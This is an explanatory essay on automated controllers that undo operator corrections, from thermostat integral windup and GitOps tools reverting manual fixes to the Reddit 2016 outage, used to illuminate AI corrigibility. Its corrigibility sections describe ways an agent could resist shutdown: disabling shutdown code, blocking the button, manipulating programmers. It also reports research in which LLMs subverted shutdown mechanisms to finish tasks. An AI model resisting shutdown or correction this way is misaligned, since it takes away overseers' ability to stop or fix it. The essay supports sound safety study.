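# When automated controllers fight their human operators, and what that implies for corrigibility

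## Controllers, overrides and corrigibility

An automatic controller is a device or program that keeps something at a target without constant human attention. A thermostat does this for a room's temperature, an autopilot for an aircraft's path, and much of the software in a data centre for the programs running there. Each has an operator, the person entitled to direct, correct or stop it, and sometimes the two work against each other. In April 1994, the pilots of a China Airlines Airbus coming in to land at Nagoya, Japan, tried to push the nose down while the autopilot moved a tail surface to raise it, and 264 of the 271 people on board died. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994).

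AI safety researchers worry about a related problem with AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own means. They want these agents to accept correction, a disposition they call corrigibility. The resemblance between this problem and earlier accidents like Nagoya is partly real and partly misleading, and working out which parts are which takes a little control engineering.

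### The feedback loop

A thermostat set to 20 °C measures the air temperature, compares the reading with 20, turns the heater on if the room is too cold or off if it is warm enough, and then repeats the cycle. Control engineers call the desired state, here 20 °C, the setpoint. The heater is the actuator, the part through which the controller changes the world. On an aircraft the actuator might be an elevator (the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down), and in software it might be a write to a configuration. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the chapter summary of a textbook on feedback systems, treats this cycle of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept in control.

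A real thermostat leaves a small gap between the temperatures at which it turns the heater on and off, so that the heater does not switch too often. It might start the heater at 19.5 °C and stop it at 20.5 °C. If the room cools to 19.4 °C, the heater comes on, whether the cause is a cold night or an open door. Engineers call anything that pushes the measured quantity away from its target a disturbance. The lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* course list doors, the weather outside and the number of people in the house as examples for a thermostat. The thermostat can cope with all of these without identifying them because it responds only to their combined effect on the temperature, and this is the main reason feedback is so useful.

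Much modern software runs on the same kind of loop. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, keeps a record of what should be running, and its controllers compare that record with the live system and correct any difference. This is called a reconciliation loop. *Controllers*, a page of the Kubernetes documentation, uses a room thermostat as its example and defines a control loop as one that does not terminate. A thermostat keeps working after the room reaches 20 °C, so it still responds to a change that someone makes an hour or a month later.

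A controller's mode is the setting that determines which target it aims for and which inputs it responds to. A thermostat in "away" mode, for example, might hold 12 °C regardless of the dial setting. A controller's authority is how far and how fast it can move its actuator. A small electric heater has too little authority to keep a room at 20 °C with the front door open in January, but a big boiler might have enough.

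### Three ways to intervene

Suppose the owner of the house finds 20 °C too warm for sleeping and wants 17 °C.

The owner can turn the dial down, which changes the desired state. The heater then stays off while the room cools, and afterwards the loop holds the room near 17 °C as steadily as it held it near 20 °C before. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to set goals, and to re-set them later, as the first thing any person or institution needs to be in control of anything. But the owner has to change the target that the controller actually reads. If a schedule on somebody's phone writes 20 °C back to the thermostat at six every morning, the dial holds only a temporary copy of the target, and the owner's correction lasts until six.

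The owner can instead leave the dial alone and open a window. This is an override, a direct change to the state of the room while the controller is running. The temperature falls to 19.5 °C, the heater starts, and if it has enough authority, it brings the room back to 20 °C. A reversion occurs when the controller undoes an override. Switching the heater off by hand is an override of the actuator, and the thermostat reverts it too if it can switch the heater back on when the next reading is low.

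An override can also appear to succeed while the controller is still working against it. On a very cold night, an open window may keep the room at the 17 °C the owner wants even though the boiler is running at full power. The heat lost through the window happens to balance the heat from the boiler, so the room warms quickly once the owner shuts the window.

The remaining choice is to switch the thermostat off, which engineers call disengagement. This works as long as nothing turns the heating back on. A timer, another member of the household, or a restart with the old settings after a power cut might do so. A second controller might too. In the Kubernetes example, a different controller can start a frost-protection heater when the room is very cold, so switching off the thermostat does not necessarily switch off the heating. Kubernetes also lets users arrange for another part of the system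 to take over when a built-in controller fails. This is sensible protection against crashes, but it means that stopping one process may not stop the work.

Switching off a controller also has a drawback, because nobody is then in charge of the state it was controlling. This is harmless in a bedroom, but Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that it can be extremely unsafe for people when the system is controlling an aircraft or a self-driving car. On their account, people usually want a shutdown to hand control safely to a human or another system, and simply switching off is the special case where nobody needs to take over.

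A controller yields when it lets an override stand. It can do this by disengaging, by adopting the new value as its target, or by giving up the disputed actuator while it continues to manage the rest. Some heating systems yield when the owner opens a window, using a sensor on the window frame to cut the heat. Designers have to add the sensor and its rule, because a basic control loop includes neither.

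### What corrigibility means

In ordinary English, a corrigible person is someone others can correct. The technical sense comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which calls an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Under this definition, the creators decide what counts as a correction, so an agent that accepted only the corrections it agreed with would not be corrigible. The corrections that matter most are likely to be the ones a mistaken agent would reject.

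*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives three reasons why an AI system's goal might need correcting after release. The developers may have specified the goal badly, as when they train a system to give answers that users approve of and it learns to flatter them. The goal may have been fine, but the system may have generalised wrongly from its training examples to unfamiliar situations. Or the developers may change their minds about what they want, as a householder does when turning down a thermostat.

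Soares and colleagues set four conditions that a corrigible agent has to meet at the least:

1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least lets the programmers know.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any new agent it creates must be corrigible too.

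A thermostat only partly meets the first of Soares and colleagues' four criteria. People can adjust it with the dial or turn it off with the switch, but if they open a window to cool the room, it runs the heater to compensate. It meets the second criterion only because it has no means of deceiving anyone. It fails the third because it does nothing about a broken off switch, and the fourth hardly applies because it doesn't build anything. Soares and colleagues clearly had in mind a system with many more options than running a heater to reach a set temperature.

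Most of their paper deals with the shutdown problem, a smaller puzzle in which the only form of correction is a button that stops the agent. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Any agents it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal. This last requirement makes the puzzle hard, because a machine that does nothing is easy to stop. Nayebi (2026) restates these requirements and explains that the approach is appealing because it offers a safety target that does not depend on first writing down everything people value.

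*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops from the list the requirement that an agent avoid causing its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. The paper also ties the problem to particular circumstances, since people may want different shutdown behaviour in different situations. The objection to the requirement seems right about honest warnings. But Soares and colleagues were concerned with a more harmful case, in which an agent that scores higher when it is off might deliberately do harm to frighten its programmers into shutting it down. A good statement of the requirement would allow honest warnings but rule out harm intended to provoke a shutdown.

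### Blind reversion, a missing stop and deliberate resistance

When a machine carries on after its operator corrects it, the operator learns very little about why, because the behavior can have at least three quite different causes.

One is blind reversion, the case of the thermostat and the window. The loop acts on the difference between the reading and the target. The operator is not part of the calculation, so the loop would respond the same way if a gale had blown the window open. Oregon State University's *The Nagoya A300 Accident*, which draws on the Japanese accident report, presents the crash as an example of a conflict in goals between the automatic flight system and the crew. That is a fair description of what happened in the air, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the autopilot was aware of the crew and trying to defeat them.

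Another is the lack of a working stop. Here the controller need not undo anything, because the operator has no effective way to halt it. Perhaps nobody built a switch, nobody on duty knows which switch it is, or the command never reaches the part doing the damage. If the contacts in the heater's relay weld shut, the heater stays on even with the thermostat off and the dial at zero. A controller can also act too fast for the operator to stop it. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people and machines work on different time scales, and that serious difficulties follow when the machine is much faster. If an operator needs a minute to find the stop button, a trading program can lose a fortune before the operator presses it.

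Deliberate resistance requires much more of a system. It has to model its operator, foresee a correction, and choose actions that make the correction less likely or less effective. Soares and colleagues list some of the options: disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, manipulating the programmers so that they never press it, and building new agents that have no button. They say that it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down on command, and that the problem arises only when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options like these. Critch and Krueger compare such an agent to an employee crafty enough to use legal technicalities to avoid being fired. The agent need not act out of spite. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent that treats its goal as settled has something to lose from the mere possibility of a human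 override.

Timing helps to distinguish blind reversion from deliberate resistance. Blind reversion starts after the override and acts on whatever the operator has just changed. If the owner cools a room by opening a window, the thermostat reheats the room but does nothing to the window. Deliberate resistance can begin before the override, and it can target the means of correction, including the button, the records and the people. It also depends on information about the operator. If the owner announces that the window will be open tonight, the thermostat behaves no differently, but a planning agent that heard the announcement could start preparing.

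A rule for yielding to the operator fixes a controller that blindly reverts the operator's changes, and a fast enough stop fixes one that operators can't halt in time. Neither is sufficient against an agent that can foresee its use, because the agent can plan around it.

The engineering cases, from aviation, data centres and financial trading, all involve blind reversion, a missing stop, or both. None required the machine to model its operator. The concern about advanced AI is mainly about deliberate resistance, so accident reports can help explain part of that concern but are not evidence for the rest.

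Current AI models only partly resemble thermostats. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen large language models, several of which sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. No thermostat interferes with the mechanism that shuts it down. But when Google DeepMind researchers examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in a similar environment, they traced the behaviour to a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the resistance vanished once the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown came first, so changing the instruction corrected the model much as changing the setting corrects a thermostat.

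## Why a feedback loop treats a correction as an error

When a thermostat reheats a room after somebody opens a window, it is doing what its designers wanted. Control engineers call this disturbance rejection. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, lists it among four goals of good control. The better a controller rejects disturbances, the less an operator can change the temperature by acting directly on the room.

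### How much of a push survives

An ordinary thermostat only turns its heater on or off, but a proportional controller varies the heater's output in proportion to the error, which is the target temperature minus the measured temperature. The controller's gain, K, is the number of percentage points of heater output it adds for each degree of error. The room's gain, G, is the number of degrees each extra point of output eventually warms the room. Engineers call the product KG the loop gain. If KG is 9, one degree of error adds enough output to eventually warm the room by nine degrees.

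Suppose the room is steady at its target, and the operator opens a window that would cool it by d degrees if the heater's output stayed the same. Call the actual drop x. The controller responds to a drop of x by adding Kx points of output, which warm the room by KGx. So

x = d − KGx, which gives x = d / (1 + KG).

With a loop gain of 9, opening a window that would otherwise cool the room by 5 °C cools it by only 0.5 °C. The operator gets a tenth of the change and would have to push ten times as hard to get all of it. Franklin and his co-authors give the example of a car's cruise control with a loop gain of 100. A 1% slope slows the car by 5 mph without feedback, but by only about 0.05 mph with it.

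If the operator instead lowers the target by r degrees, similar algebra shows that the room's temperature falls by r × KG / (1 + KG), or nine tenths of the request when KG is 9. In a controller that acts only on the error, these two fractions always add up to one, so raising the gain makes the room follow its target more closely but reduces the effect of the operator's direct corrections by the same amount. A designer can partly avoid this trade-off by calculating the heater's output directly from the target, but Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, point out that this requires precise knowledge of how the process responds, which engineers usually lack.

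Some loops don't need to resist changes so strongly. *Controller Design*, a chapter of a textbook by Åström and Hägglund, describes surge tanks, which factories use to smooth out differences between production stages. The tank levels are supposed to fluctuate, so the ideal controller does nothing unless a tank is about to overflow or run dry. But lowering a controller's gain weakens its resistance to all changes, whether they come from the weather or the operator.

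The gain also can't be raised indefinitely. Heating takes time to change the temperature, and a controller that reacts too strongly to old readings overshoots, then overcorrects. In one of Åström and Murray's simulations, proportional gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave 50%, 33% and 17% of the original error, with more oscillation each time. At a gain of 8, the system becomes unstable. Engineers therefore can't eliminate the error just by raising the gain.

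Their usual answer is integral action, which adds up the error over time and uses the running total as well as the present error:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt

Here u is the controller's output, e is the error, Kp is the proportional gain (the K from before), and Ki sets how fast the accumulated error changes the output. Åström and Murray give a short proof that the integral term removes the steady error. Suppose the system has settled with a constant output and a constant, nonzero error. The integral would then grow without limit, so the output couldn't be constant. The system can therefore settle only if the error is zero.

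A steady push from the operator has no lasting effect as long as the heater has enough power to counter it. Even a slight error keeps the output climbing until the room is back at its target, so an operator who wants to keep the room cool by opening a window has to keep opening it wider. Integral action is close to universal in industry. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID control. PID control is the formula above plus a third term, often left out, for how fast the error is changing.

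### A hand and a gust of wind

The formula includes the error but not its cause, so a loop with integral action, like a plain thermostat, cannot distinguish an operator's correction from any other source of error. In robotics, where the operator's hand is often on the machine, that correction can be a physical push. *Human-Robot Interaction via Meta-Learning Based Mode Recognition and Adaptive Control* (2026) models a robot arm with a single disturbance term for internal friction, unmodelled dynamics and external forces, including a person's push. The paper then has to add a separate, learned parameter to represent the human's part.

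A robot can yield to a push without treating the push as a correction. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) reviews several ways in which robots respond to being pushed. Some resist, some go limp, and the most common kind give way like a spring, but all of them return to the planned path once the person lets go. Losey and colleagues argue that a push is often evidence that the plan is wrong, as when somebody pushes down a robot arm that is carrying a coffee mug too high above the table. They built a controller that uses pushes to revise its estimate of what the person wants, and in their user studies people preferred it. But human pushes are imprecise, and a robot that learned from every aspect of a push also learned things nobody had meant to teach it, so they limited each update to the feature of the task that the person was most likely trying to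 correct.

*MOMO* (2026) uses a simpler rule. When the measured contact along an axis passes a threshold, the robot replaces its planned position on that axis with the position the person has pushed it to. The researchers had to disable the robot's collision stop while this feature was on, because any touch could otherwise have halted the arm. In both designs, somebody had to write a rule for when a disturbance counts as an instruction, and such a rule can mistake an accidental push for an instruction or fail to recognize a real one.

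### How opposition builds up

Integral action causes a second problem for operators, which engineers call integral windup. The running total keeps growing as long as the error lasts, even if the controller's output has no effect.

A room's temperature controller has a target of 20 °C, on a day when the heater must run at 40% to hold 20 °C and at 36% to hold 18 °C. The controller adds 5 percentage points of output per degree of error (Kp = 5), and its integral term grows by 0.5 points per degree of error per minute (Ki = 0.5). The operator wants 18 °C and uses the heater's own control to fix it at 36%. The controller keeps calculating an output, but that output no longer reaches the heater.

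Once the room has settled at 18 °C, the error is a constant 2 °C, so the integral grows by 0.5 × 2 = 1 point every minute. After an hour it has stored 60 points of extra heating, not counting the smaller amount it stored while the room was cooling. When the operator then lets go, the controller's output is the original 40 points, plus 10 for the present error, plus the stored 60. That comes to 110%, so the heater jumps from 36% to full power.

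The room then warms past 20 °C, because the stored 60 points are still there when the error reaches zero, and they shrink only while the room is above its target. For the heater to settle back at 40%, the integral has to return to its starting value, so the 120 degree-minutes the room spent below its target have to be matched by at least 120 above it, such as an hour at 22 °C or two hours at 21 °C. The operator wanted a cooler room, but its average temperature over the whole episode is no lower than 20 °C.

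If the operator instead holds the room at 18 °C by opening a window, the same total builds up, but now the heater actually runs harder each minute until it reaches its limit. On an aircraft, the slow-moving stabiliser trim in the tail can build up a force against the pilot in much the same way.

Windup occurs whenever the actuator can't deliver what the controller calculates, even with no operator involved. Åström and Murray simulate a car whose cruise control meets a hill so steep that the throttle opens fully and the car still slows down. The car reaches the hill 5 seconds into the simulation and is back at its set speed by 25 seconds. But the integral has built up so much by then that the throttle stays wide open, and the car overshoots and doesn't settle until about 40 seconds.

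It can also build up in a controller that the operator has not touched. Engineers often arrange controllers in a cascade, where an outer controller calculates the target for an inner one. In a heating system, a room controller might use room temperature to set a target for the boiler water, while an inner controller runs the burner to reach it. *PID Control*, another chapter of Åström and Hägglund's book, warns that the outer controller can wind up when somebody switches the inner one to manual. The operator then controls the burner and may think nothing more needs doing, while the room controller keeps accumulating an error that it can no longer correct.

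### Handing control back

Engineers have long known about windup and have several remedies, collectively called anti-windup. The simplest is to stop adding to the integral under certain conditions, such as when the actuator is at its limit. *PID Control* notes that a crude version of this can leave the controller stuck with a permanent error if the integral is large when it freezes. A better version freezes the integral only when the next update would push the output further past the limit.

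This rule works well for the car on the hill but badly for the operator holding the heater at 36%, because 36% is far from either limit. The rule does nothing until the controller's own calculated output reaches 100%, which takes 50 minutes in the example. By then the integral has stored 50 points.

A more general remedy is back-calculation, which compares what the controller calculated with what the actuator actually did. Call the calculated output v and the heater's actual output u. The controller subtracts v from u, divides the result by a time constant Tt, and feeds it back into the integral, I:

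rate of change of I = Ki·e + (u − v) / Tt

In normal running u equals v, so the extra term is zero and changes nothing. When the two come apart, it pulls the integral towards whatever value would make them agree. The integral stops moving when the two terms on the right cancel, which happens at

v = u + Ki·Tt·e.

Suppose the heater's controller has this feature, with a Tt of one minute. The operator again fixes the heater at 36% and holds the room at 18 °C. Within a few minutes, the calculated output settles at 36 + 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 37%. It stays there however long the operator keeps control, and when the operator hands control back, the heater moves by one percentage point instead of 64.

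Engineers call this tracking, because the controller's calculated output follows the one the operator has chosen. The tutorial *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* explains why the same mechanism handles both the steep hill and the operator. In each case, the controller's output no longer matches what the process receives, and it matters little whether a physical limit or a person caused the mismatch.

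Tracking only works if the controller has the right value for u, though. *PID Control* allows designers either to measure the actuator's position or to calculate it from a model of the actuator's limits. Åström and Murray's sample code calculates it. That works for a saturated throttle, but a model that contains only the limits would not detect a person manually overriding a heater. The controller would continue to operate as if the heater had followed its command, and the integral would wind up as before.

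Most industrial controllers avoid this by having a manual mode as well as an automatic one. In manual mode, the operator sets the output through the controller itself, so the controller has that value to track. Designs differ in how they return to automatic. According to *Practical PID Controller Features*, a page of an online textbook, some crude controllers keep evaluating their formula in manual mode and jump back to the calculated value when the operator returns them to automatic.

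The remedy is bumpless transfer. *Implementation*, also from Åström and Hägglund's book, defines it as making sure that the manual and automatic outputs match at the moment of switching. McMillan's *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?* gives the standard calculation, which sets the controller's stored bias to the manual output minus the gain times the error. For the heater, that is 36 − 5 × 2 = 26. At the switch, the controller adds its 10 points of proportional output to this bias, so the output stays at 36%. Utility indifference, a similar proposal for AI agents, adjusts an agent's payoffs so that the agent has nothing to gain or lose from a shutdown.

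But even after a smooth handover, the controller can undo the operator's change. With the target still at 20 °C, the integral starts growing again at about a point a minute, and the room soon returns to the temperature the operator didn't want. McMillan was answering an engineer, Brian Hrankowsky, who had found that people used "bumpless transfer" to mean two different things. In about 99% of cases at Hrankowsky's plants, it meant that the controller also took the current temperature as its new target. In the other 1%, it meant only that the output didn't jump, and integral action then drove the process back to the old target. McMillan answered that every loop must avoid the jump, but that adopting the new target, which engineers call setpoint tracking, should depend on what the process and its operators need.

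The arrangements compare as follows for the operator who holds the room at 18 °C and then hands control back:

| Arrangement | Heater output on release, after 10 minutes | After an hour | Where the room settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60% | 100% | 20 °C |
| Integral freezes at the heater's limits | 60% | 100% | 20 °C |
| Tracking, Tt of one minute | 37% | 37% | 20 °C |
| Bumpless transfer, old target kept | 36% | 36% | 20 °C |
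| Bumpless transfer with setpoint tracking | 36% | 36% | 18 °C |

Only the last arrangement keeps the controller from undoing the operator's change. *Practical PID Controller Features* notes that some processes need a fixed target, so this arrangement isn't always the right choice. For example, if a technician puts a vaccine refrigerator into manual mode for repairs and it warms to 12 °C, the controller should not adopt 12 °C as its new target.

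These protections can also be lost. In some early controllers, a motor drove the valve directly and did the integrating itself, so the integral stopped growing when the valve stopped moving. Other manufacturers of analogue equipment had their own ways of preventing windup, which they often kept as trade secrets. When the industry moved to computers, it kept the formula but lost much of this knowledge. *Implementation* says that engineers took quite a while to appreciate anti-windup again, partly because the old hardware had provided some good features automatically. A digital controller that copied the formula exactly could therefore be worse for the operator than the machine it replaced.

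### Why operators can't always change the target

An operator who wants a cooler room should usually turn down the dial rather than interfere with the window or the heater. The high gain that counteracts a disturbance also makes the room follow a change of target, and with integral action the temperature settles exactly where the operator set it. This approach assumes that the operator can change the target, that the target can represent what the operator wants, that the change takes effect soon enough, and that the underlying measurements are sound.

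Sometimes the operator cannot change the target. On a hot day in August 2022, about 22,000 customers of the utility Xcel Energy in Colorado could not adjust their thermostats for several hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that one household's thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), and that some people complained of 88 °F (31 °C) indoors. They had all joined a scheme that paid them to let Xcel adjust their air conditioning at times of high demand. Customers could normally override those adjustments, but as the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022) explains, Xcel could lock the thermostats in an emergency. The thermostats had not malfunctioned. They had two operators who wanted different things, and Xcel had the final say. Factories also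 restrict access, often for good reasons, by limiting the range of targets an operator may enter or by having another controller supply the target.

The operator may also be unable to rewrite a target that is wrong. The person watching Losey and colleagues' robot knows that the mug is too high, but the robot's software computes its path from a weighted list of considerations. The person can't edit those weights and may not know they exist, so they can only correct the robot by pushing its arm.

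A new target can also be slow to take effect. Engineers sometimes limit how fast a target may change so that a sudden swing doesn't upset other equipment, and windup can add further delay. Suppose the controller has no anti-windup, and the operator who held the room at 18 °C for an hour sets the target to 18 °C just before letting go. The error is now zero, but the integral still holds the original 40 points plus the stored 60, so the heater goes to full power. The room will settle at the new target only after it has been too warm for long enough to drain the integral, which may be too late in an emergency.

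The hardest cases involve a bad sensor. A feedback loop counteracts disturbances to the room's temperature, but it follows errors in the measurement. With integral action, the *reading* settles at the target, so if the sensor reads 3 °C too high, the room settles 3 °C too low. Franklin and his co-authors mention that one of them had new ovens installed against the wall that holds the thermostat. When dinner is baking on a cold day, that author's study gets freezing cold unless somebody resets the thermostat. Changing the target works here because the error is fairly steady and its cause is obvious, although somebody has to change it back when the oven cools. It works less well when the controller computes the target itself. Some thermostats use a motion detector to check whether anybody is home, and they might treat the house as empty when somebody is sitting still with a book. If the thermostat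 keeps recalculating the target, a correction to the dial could last only until the next calculation.

If a sensor fails completely, the operator can't compensate by changing the target. Suppose the heater's sensor sticks at 15 °C while the target is 20 °C. The error stays at 5 °C, so the integral climbs by 2.5 points a minute until the heater is at full power, however hot the room gets. Lowering the target to 18 °C only slows the climb to 1.5 points a minute. With a target below 15 °C, the integral falls until the heater shuts off and stays off, however cold the room gets. This is why *Practical PID Controller Features* has technicians switch a controller to manual before they disconnect its sensor. Without a working measurement, the operator has to control the heater by hand.

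## Software that restores the recorded state and undoes manual fixes

In a data centre, the intended state of a system is often recorded in a file that a program reads every few minutes. If an engineer repairs the running system without changing the file, the program undoes the repair.

Kubernetes runs programs on a group of machines called a cluster. An engineer who wants three copies of a web server describes them in a short file called a manifest. Kubernetes stores the description as an object called a Deployment, with fields such as the number of copies (replicas), the program's version and the memory each copy can use. If a machine fails and one copy stops running, the reconciliation loop starts a new copy.

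Many companies put a second loop on top of this one. They keep their manifests in Git, which records every version of the files and who changed what, and use a tool such as Flux or Argo CD to apply them to the cluster. This arrangement is called GitOps. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) explains that Flux periodically does a trial run of applying the version in Git, looks for differences from the live cluster, and corrects them. These differences are called drift, and they include any edits somebody has made by hand with kubectl, the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes.

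Kubernetes treats a manual edit to the live object as a new target, while Flux treats it as an error. Suppose the manifest in Git specifies three copies of an application, and an engineer changes the live object to five to handle a rush of customers. Kubernetes starts two more. At its next check, Flux finds that the object doesn't match Git and changes it back to three, so Kubernetes shuts two copies down. The edit doesn't last because the engineer changed only the live object, which Flux restores from the manifest.

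Even restarting a program can trigger this. The usual kubectl restart command adds a timestamp to the object. According to the Flux FAQ, version 2.5 of Flux removes that timestamp, which makes Kubernetes deploy the program's copies again. An engineer can prevent this by running the command under a special name that Flux recognises, but this only protects additions, and Flux still resets any field that has a value in Git to that value.

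### An emergency fix

Suppose an online shop uses Argo CD, and a new version of its checkout program crashes whenever somebody pays. The engineer on call edits the live Deployment to bring back the previous version. How long this fix lasts depends on settings that somebody chose long before the crash. Argo CD's term for applying the Git version to the cluster is a sync, and Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* describes the settings that control it:

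| Setting | When Argo CD removes the fix |
|---|---|
| Automated sync off | When somebody next starts a sync by hand |
| Automated sync on, self-heal off (the default) | At the next change in Git or in the application's parameters |
| Automated sync on, self-heal on | After about 5 seconds |

With self-heal off, Argo CD attempts one sync for each combination of commit (a saved change in Git) and parameters. Editing the live cluster creates no commit, so Argo CD doesn't undo the edit straight away. But the next commit triggers a sync, even if it is unrelated to the edit. If a colleague corrects a spelling mistake in the shop's manifests the next morning, the sync also reinstalls the crashing checkout, possibly while the engineer who fixed it is asleep.

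With self-heal on, Argo CD undoes the engineer's fix and the crash returns within seconds, leaving the engineer little time to check that the fix worked. The user guide gives the self-heal delay as 5 seconds, but the parameter file for version 3.2.1 lists a delay that starts at 2 seconds and grows with repeated attempts.

The engineer might then try Argo CD's rollback feature, but it is unavailable while automated sync is on. This is presumably because a rollback would leave the cluster behind the latest commit, and the loop would undo that too.

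The engineer can still correct the manifest in Git, which changes the target that Argo CD reads. Argo CD picks up the change within three minutes by default, but making the change may take much longer at a company that requires tests and a colleague's approval before each commit. Alternatively, the engineer can turn automated sync off, repair the live system, correct Git, and turn automated sync back on. Clearing the setting instead of changing it to "false" leaves automated sync running, because Argo CD treats a blank (null) value as "on". If self-heal is on and Git still contains the broken version when automated sync resumes, Argo CD restores that version within seconds.

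Companies that rely on these tools write the pause into their emergency procedures. GitLab's *Incident Response*, under the heading "Make it stop", tells engineers to suspend Flux before they patch a service and resume it after the incident. It warns that other controllers, such as one that adjusts how much memory each copy of a program gets, stay active while Flux is suspended and may also interfere with the fix.

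### When another controller manages the off switch

The switch for automated sync is itself a field in an object called an Application, which specifies what Argo CD should deploy and how. Instead of writing hundreds of these objects by hand, a company can write one template, called an ApplicationSet. Another controller then generates the Applications and keeps them matching the template. According to Argo CD's documentation, changing the sync switch in one of these generated Applications has no effect.

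When software turns itself back on after an operator switches it off, it is restoring the recorded state, just as it would after any other manual change. To the engineer, this looks like a refusal to be switched off, but the system hasn't necessarily foreseen the shutdown or represented it in any way.

An operator can get around this by turning off automated sync in the template, which pauses every application that follows the template's setting. Argo CD's *Controlling if/when the ApplicationSet controller modifies Application resources* also describes a narrower option, a rule that makes the outer controller ignore the sync settings. Once someone has added this rule, ideally before an emergency, engineers can pause applications individually.

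These exemptions can also fail in ways that are hard to predict. Suppose an application takes its files from two repositories, and an ignore rule lets an engineer point the first one at a branch containing a bug fix. If somebody then changes the setting for the second repository, the controller replaces the whole list of repositories, including the entry the rule was meant to protect, and the application loses the bug fix. The controller logs its changes only at the "debug" level, so the engineer may have to turn on more detailed logging to find out what happened.

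Google's Config Sync, which also copies a recorded configuration into clusters, has a similar structure. A controller called the Reconciler Manager manages the processes that do the copying. Google Cloud's *Stop and resume syncing configs* tells administrators who want to stop one of these processes to stop the Reconciler Manager first, because otherwise it reverts the change. The same behavior makes restarting easier, since the administrator starts the manager and it restores the other processes, which had been set to zero copies.

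An operator generally has to stop the outermost controller first, which is simple enough if they know it exists.

### Reddit, 11 August 2016

In the summer of 2016, Reddit was moving its servers to a newer type of network at Amazon. The last piece to move was ZooKeeper, a shared register in which every server recorded that it was running. An autoscaler used this register to tell which servers were healthy. It added servers when traffic rose, removed them when it fell, and replaced any that failed.

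In his conference talk *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, Neil Williams, who led Reddit's infrastructure team, explained what went wrong. He said the engineers planned to set up a new register, stop the autoscaler, point each server at the new register, and then restart the autoscaler reading from the new register. They needed to stop the autoscaler because every server they moved would disappear from the old register and look dead to it.

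Reddit's engineers had stopped the autoscaler and moved about a third of the servers to a new register when about a third of the servers suddenly shut down. Puppet, a tool that keeps machines in their recorded configuration, checked the autoscaler's machine every half hour. On one of these checks, it found the autoscaler off and restarted it. The autoscaler was still reading the old register, so it classed the servers that had moved as unhealthy and terminated them. This took 16 seconds, according to the explanation that Reddit's infrastructure leader posted at the time, which BYU SE's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11* quotes.

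The autoscaler soon supplied new servers, but some of the lost ones had been caches, which hold frequently used data in memory to reduce the load on the databases. The new caches started empty, and the databases couldn't handle the extra requests. BYU SE reports an hour and a half of downtime, followed by another hour and a half of slow service.

Accounts of the outage disagree on some details. BYU SE dates it to 2017, but Williams places it in mid-2016, and The Register reported that it happened on a Thursday, which fits 11 August in 2016 but not in 2017. The Register says the package management system switched ZooKeeper back on. Williams's first-hand account makes clear that the system switched the autoscaler back on, and O'Reilly's *Governor*, an extract from the book *Release It!*, agrees. The extract says the autoscaler shut down nearly every machine, while Williams says it shut down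 about a third.

Two control loops failed together here. Puppet blindly reverted an override, and the autoscaler then acted on bad measurements. The difference in their speeds made things worse. Puppet ran only every half hour, so the autoscaler stayed off long enough for the engineers to believe they had stopped it. Once it restarted, it did its damage faster than anyone could have intervened.

Williams concluded that the engineers should have had a checklist that a colleague had reviewed, and that they could have put an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script so that it would quit at once if anything restarted it. The exit command would work only if Puppet didn't also manage the script's contents. Williams also concluded that the autoscaler should have been unable to terminate a large share of the servers at once, and Reddit built that limit into the next version. The limit would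 not have stopped Puppet from restarting the autoscaler, but it would have made the restart much less harmful, and it doesn't require any information about what the operators are trying to do. The most direct way to prevent the reversion would have been to pause Puppet first, or to change its record so that the autoscaler's desired state was "stopped".

### Two outages that were not reversions

Automation has made plenty of other outages worse. Unlike Reddit's, two of the best known, at Facebook in 2010 and Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2025, did not involve a controller undoing an operator's override.

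Facebook's programs kept copies of configuration values in a cache. When a program found an invalid value there, it fetched a new one from a permanent store, which ran on a group of databases. This worked well as long as the permanent value was valid. Facebook explained on the day of the outage that its engineers had changed a permanent value to one the programs interpreted as invalid. Every program tried to replace its copy at the same time, and hundreds of thousands of queries a second overwhelmed the databases. The programs treated each database error as another invalid value and deleted the cached copy, which led to yet another query.

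The queries therefore continued even after the engineers had fixed the original problem. Nothing reversed their correction, but by then the loop was producing the errors it was responding to. Facebook had no way to stop it and let the databases recover except to cut off all traffic to them, which meant turning off the whole site. The engineers then let users back gradually and left the repair system off. The outage lasted about two and a half hours and was Facebook's worst in more than four years.

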